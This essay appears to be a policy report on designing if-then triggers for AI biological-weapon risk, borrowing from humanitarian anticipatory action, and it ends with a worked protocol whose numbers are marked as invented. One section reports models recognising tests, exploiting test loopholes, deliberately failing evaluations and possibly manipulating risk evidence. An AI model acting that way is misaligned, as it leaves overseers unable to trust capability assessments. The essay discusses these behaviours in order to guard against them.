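In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a more practical trial. The trial gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI help would complete all three. In fact 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. These percentages represent about four and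 five people, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI.

Models did well on a written test sooner than experts expected, but gave beginners less practical help than forecasters expected. A written test will probably give early alarms that are often false, so it suits a readiness trigger. Laboratory work suits an action trigger because it is closer to the harm.

This record covers whether a model can help someone, but not whether that help would lead to an attack. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. Under the cost-loss rule, a 1% chance could justify safeguards that a 0.005% chance would not, and we can't use past data to tell which estimate is right.

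### Retroactive if-then commitments

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* offers a rough substitute for a hindcast. Developers would now adopt the safeguards they would have promised if they had written commitments several years ago. One example is a hypothetical list from 2020 under which developers would pause if an AI model seemed deceptive, broke out of containment in a simple experiment or showed some ability to act as an agent. The post concludes that models have done or nearly done all of these things, and that companies should therefore pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies adopt them.

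If AI capabilities grow gradually, people can get used to each step and never feel that it is time to act. Asking what they would have promised in 2020 helps guard against this by showing how far their standards have moved.

The weakness is that the writer chose the conditions in hindsight, when AI had already met or nearly met all of them. A list actually written in 2020 would probably have included events that still haven't happened and left out some that have. A flood planner could get a perfect score the same way, by looking at past river levels and setting the threshold just below each flood, but that score would be no help in predicting the next one.

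People may also have learned since 2020 that one of the conditions was a poor sign of danger. That can be a good reason to drop it, but a company that simply wanted to carry on would make the same argument.

Dated documents avoid much of this problem. Before o3 matched the virologists, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. This forecast included the condition before it was met, but no planned response.

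Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after o3 had met the condition, and their median forecaster put the risk of a similar outbreak at 0.3%, not 1.5%. This suggests that people may take a warning sign less seriously once it arrives. It doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two studies surveyed different groups and defined the outbreak slightly differently. People may have found that the sign meant less than they thought, or just got used to it, and a written commitment would force them to explain which.

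Developers' discarded policies are another source. Whenever a company rewrites a threshold, it could check its current models against the old wording and publish what the old rule would have required. The wording of a 2023 policy is fixed, but people may read vague passages differently once they know what happened later, so an outsider should do the checking.

### When the forecaster builds the hazard

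An AI developer builds the hazard it measures, so it can stop that hazard, whereas a flood forecaster can't stop a flood. Measuring its own hazard also gives the developer a conflict of interest, which outside evaluators can reduce. The harder problem is that a successful response removes the evidence that it was needed.

People who fight epidemics have the same problem. OCHA's *Acting Ahead of Epidemics* (2026) points out that early action changes the course of an epidemic, which it can't do for a storm. If cholera fades in a district after an agency cleans the water, the agency may have stopped it, or it may have been fading anyway. The agency can at least compare the district with others that got no help. An AI developer can't see what would have happened without its safeguards, but it can test them one at a time. For example, it can pay people to attack its filters and count how many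 succeed. This would show whether the filters work, though not whether anyone would have attacked.

False alarms are also harder to identify for AI than for floods. A flood season ends, but a dangerous capability lasts as long as anyone can run the model, so even ten years without harm wouldn't prove that the alarm was false.

The best approach is to agree in advance what will count as a false alarm and when to check for one. Laboratory trials that finish too late to guide a model's release are still useful because they can show that an earlier alarm was false. With enough such results, a developer could start to build a hindcast, which tests a trigger against past cases.

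### Models that recognise a test

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests. Developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and could then manipulate the evidence.

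The nearest humanitarian parallel is a government that blocks surveys to hide a famine. One defence is to use several indicators, so that anyone hiding the problem has to distort all of them. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, OCHA's cholera plan tracks suspected cases, deaths and cases per head in each health zone. The trigger requires at least one of these to stay at the highest warning level for three weeks in a row, plus one confirmed case.

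A developer could similarly combine written tests, laboratory trials and reports of misuse. Combining sources helps less here than it does with cholera, because much of the evidence comes from the same model. If the model hides an ability in one test, it may hide it in the others too, and humanitarian practice offers no good solution to that problem.

A developer can treat high and low scores differently. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't easily fake a skill it lacks unless it has already seen the answers. A high score should therefore be enough to start a response, but ending one should take more than a low score. Anthropic took a similar approach in February 2026. It judged that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but it acknowledged that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway.

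### Are drought and epidemics closer models?

Like AI risk, drought builds up slowly and gives many partial signs. PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action for drought in Southern Madagascar* describes a plan that combines seasonal forecasts, soil moisture, plant growth, food prices and families' diets into one score for each district. Officials move from monitoring to alert to action, which can start when the score reaches 55%. Three districts reached the trigger in July 2023, before the growing season started in October.

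An AI developer could copy the three stages and the combined score. But the planners in Madagascar set their levels by comparing each indicator with past crop failures and hunger. Without a similar record, a developer would have to guess how much a test score should count compared with a report of misuse.

Epidemic response is a closer match to AI risk response because acting changes the hazard itself. The Congolese cholera plan also spreads out its funding. It can pay $750,000 up to four times in two years, as outbreaks appear in different health zones. An AI developer could similarly restrict one dangerous use at a time.

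The cholera trigger counts people who are already ill, and OCHA accepts that this leaves little lead time. The closest thing to a case count for AI is the number of people a company catches misusing a model. Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse in 2026, according to *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). In one, a researcher was studying how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Such reports are worth counting, but a developer can't wait for cases to multiply, because the first successful attack could kill thousands.

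Panjabi gives an example of a better kind of trigger. In 2023, H5N1 infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Officials had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. They checked data from nearby emergency rooms, found no unusual rise and did not alert the president. The trigger prevented an unnecessary response, but it would have started one if there had been sustained spread.

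That trigger worked because it marked an observable step between a few infections and a pandemic. For AI, Panjabi looks for a similar step between written advice and laboratory work, such as proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. He would respond with wider screening by companies that make DNA to order, but he gives no number for "greatly reduced". A Senate bill on screening has not advanced since January, so work on safeguards that need a new law should start well before the trigger is met.

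### Safeguards possible only beforehand

The cash trials suggest that the first safeguards to put in place are those that would be impossible later. In Nigeria, as Anticipation Hub points out, early cash paid for steps that families could not have taken once the flood was under way, whereas in Bangladesh and Nepal the families paid later soon caught up. Only a few trials support this pattern, but the same reasoning applies to AI.

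| Safeguard | Can a developer add it after release? |
|---|---|
| Keep the model's weights private | No, because nobody can recall downloaded copies |
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Only by training the model again |
| Protect the weights from theft | Yes, but not for copies already stolen |
| Keep records of how people use the model | Yes, but not for past use |
| Limit access to approved users | Yes, if the developer runs the model on its own computers |
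| Filter questions and answers | Yes, if the developer runs the model on its own computers |

Keeping model weights private comes first because several other safeguards depend on it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, cut off users, update safeguards and withdraw the model. The company can do none of this to a downloaded copy.

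Developers also have to decide early what to leave out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material out before training to build safeguards that are harder to remove. They quote earlier research, which found that further training of a finished model usually hides its abilities under a thin "wrapper" and that more training can bring them back. Teaching a model to refuse therefore can't replace filtering its training data.

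Filters are easier to change. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company launched its Fable 5 model with a filter that diverted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic retrained the filter within weeks, and the number of diverted questions fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The company says waiting for a better filter would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

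An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is dangerous, and waiting three months for a perfect test means a loss of 1 unit. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would mean a loss of 100 units, so the average loss from publishing now is 5 units and the developer should wait. A developer that hosts the model instead can add filters when the test is finished. Three months of exposure might then mean a loss of 10 units if the model is dangerous, or 0.5 on average, which is less than the loss from waiting, so the developer should release it now.

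Withholding weights makes a company's claims harder to check. It also prevents people from running the model privately and adapting it to neglected languages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes intermediate steps, such as giving researchers access first and widening it in stages. These steps preserve some of the benefits of open weights, but each new person who holds the weights could leak them.

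The strongest objection is that one company achieves little by withholding weights if similar ones are already public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model of August 2025 scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, and that two Chinese open models did about as well. It is too late to withhold weights for abilities at that level. The argument for withholding now applies to models clearly more capable than any public one, and it is stronger if every developer uses the same threshold.

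### A worked protocol for biological weapons

People who discuss AI and biological weapons often have different thresholds in mind. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the lead author on a study by RAND, an American research institute, said AI had not yet crossed most dangerous thresholds. The same month, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant help. Weeks later, Bill Gates warned that AI had crossed a threshold for biological attacks. Panjabi agrees with Gates but observes that no response followed, because nobody had decided in advance what the response should be.

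The protocol below uses one threshold, which a model reaches if it enables people without laboratory experience to do the practical work of making a dangerous virus. **All the numbers in the table are invented.** "Evidence" in the last column means that someone has done something similar with AI, not that it has prevented an attack.

| Part | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator** | How many of 100 beginners complete three harmless laboratory tasks in eight weeks, using a version of the model without safeguards | Evidence, from the 2025 trial |
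| **Readiness trigger** | The model solves 40 of 50 recent laboratory problems that outside biologists have kept secret | Evidence that written tests give early warning; the level is a guess |
| **Action trigger** | At least 15 of the 100 beginners complete all three tasks | Forecasters' judgement |
| **Lead time** | 13 weeks from the readiness trigger to the trial result; the full safeguards take 10 weeks to build | Analogy with flood plans |
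| **Action at readiness** | Host the model but block almost all biology questions; keep the weights private; start the trial and build the full safeguards | Evidence, from Fable 5 |
| **Full action** | Give laboratory help only to verified researchers; add the strongest security; warn the government and DNA suppliers | Experts' judgement |
| **Resources** | $5 million in an account that the outside laboratory controls, and 20 named engineers | Analogy with CERF |
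| **Who decides** | The outside laboratory announces the result; the company can add safeguards but can't cancel any | Analogy with the Jamuna plan |
| **Agreed false-alarm rate** | Up to nine in ten readiness triggers and half of action triggers | Analogy with the Uganda Red Cross |
| **Stop rule** | Below 15, narrow the filters within 14 days; after full action, restrictions end in a year unless the laboratory renews them | Analogy, apart from the loosening of Fable 5's filters |
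| **Review** | The company and the laboratory publish a joint account within 60 days of each activation | Analogy with after-action reviews |

The action level of 15 is based on a forecast. Parry and colleagues asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of beginners succeeded with AI help and 5% succeeded without it. Given that result, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Setting the trigger at 15 instead of 25 leaves a margin for chance error in a single trial.

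With 100 people, chance alone would rarely cause a mistake unless the true success rate were near 15%, where 15 or more successes would be about as likely as not. If the true rate were 7%, as the forecasters expected from 2026 models, 15 or more people would succeed in about one trial in 200. If it were 25%, fewer than 15 would succeed about as rarely.

Suppose a new model solves 43 of the 50 problems. The company launches it with biology blocked, and the 20 engineers start work on the safeguards that day. They finish in week 10, three weeks before the trial result. If they had waited for the result, they would have finished in week 23. If 19 beginners succeed in the trial, the company switches on the full safeguards at once. If only six do, it narrows its filters. In that case, the company has spent $5 million, used the engineers' time and blocked biology questions for 13 weeks because of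 a false alarm.

This schedule works only if much of the preparation is done in advance. OCHA wants training and stockpiling finished before a cholera trigger is met. Under the AI protocol, the laboratory would likewise have trained its staff by then, and the company would have agreed how to verify researchers. When Hurricane Melissa approached Cuba in 2025, WFP began moving supplies after the readiness trigger was met but before warnings reached the action trigger, according to allAfrica's *COP30*.

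The full action includes DNA suppliers because filters alone may fail. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly epidemic risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies kept model weights private and guarded against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These estimates are opinions about the measures combined, so they don't show how much each one contributes.

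The weights need a stricter stop rule than the filters. The company would publish the weights only after two trials with different tasks had both stayed below the trigger and evaluators had found no sign that the model was hiding its abilities.

To score the trigger, the laboratory would repeat each trial within a year with more people. An action trigger would count as a false alarm if fewer than 10% of participants succeeded. One developer might need a decade to learn whether it was keeping to the agreed rate. If five developers each used the same protocol for two models a year, together they would have up to ten results a year. The reviews should also cover quiet periods, since plans that nobody activates go out of date. Anticipation Hub's *Closing the gap between planning and action* describes this problem in humanitarian work.

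If the protocol misses a real threat, the most likely reason is that it tests beginners working by hand. An attacker might have some training, or might send instructions to an automated laboratory, so the trial's results could be accurate for beginners but underestimate the risk. A second indicator, such as dangerous AI-designed sequences among DNA orders, would cover part of that gap.

A developer could first try the protocol on a model it has already released. This would put nobody at extra risk and show whether the engineers could build the safeguards in ten weeks.
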